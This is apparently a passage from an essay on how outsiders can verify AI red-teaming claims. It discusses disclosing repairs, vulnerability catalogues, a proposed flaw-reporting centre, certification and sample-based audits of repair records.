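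This is a good defence of withholding success rates for single exercises and keeping prompts private, but a weaker defence of withholding information about repairs. Whether a product team fixed a serious fault before release doesn't depend on how the testers sampled their prompts. The customer in the bank has a direct interest in knowing whether the fault was fixed, and telling her wouldn't harm engineers elsewhere.

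### What outsiders can check

Anybody can run the published tools, or download a Phi model and attack it. An outsider can also test a product now on sale, within its terms of use, but not the version that the red team tested a year ago. The CVE catalogue publicly records flaws in shared software, but a jailbreak or a biased picture has no obvious place in it, and NVIDIA argues in the title of a 2025 post that CVEs belong in "Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models". To fill this gap, Majumdar and colleagues propose a centre that would pass reports of AI flaws to whoever needs them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report labelled with the name of one of its models. Majumdar and colleagues also propose protecting researchers who report faults in good faith.

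Other checks are indirect. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft holds ISO 42001 certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so certification is some evidence that procedures exist, but it doesn't certify that Copilot will resist a malicious email. The article also mentions work with government AI institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore on evaluating AI. These institutes might be able to see more than the public does.

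Outsiders still have to trust that the case studies are reasonably typical, that serious findings lead to repairs, and that someone holds back unsafe products. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could check the repairs fairly easily by drawing 30 serious findings at random from the red team's records and asking for the date and proof of each repair. If the company could prove all 30 repairs, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that no more than about one serious finding in ten had gone unrepaired, and she could publish that result without naming a product.
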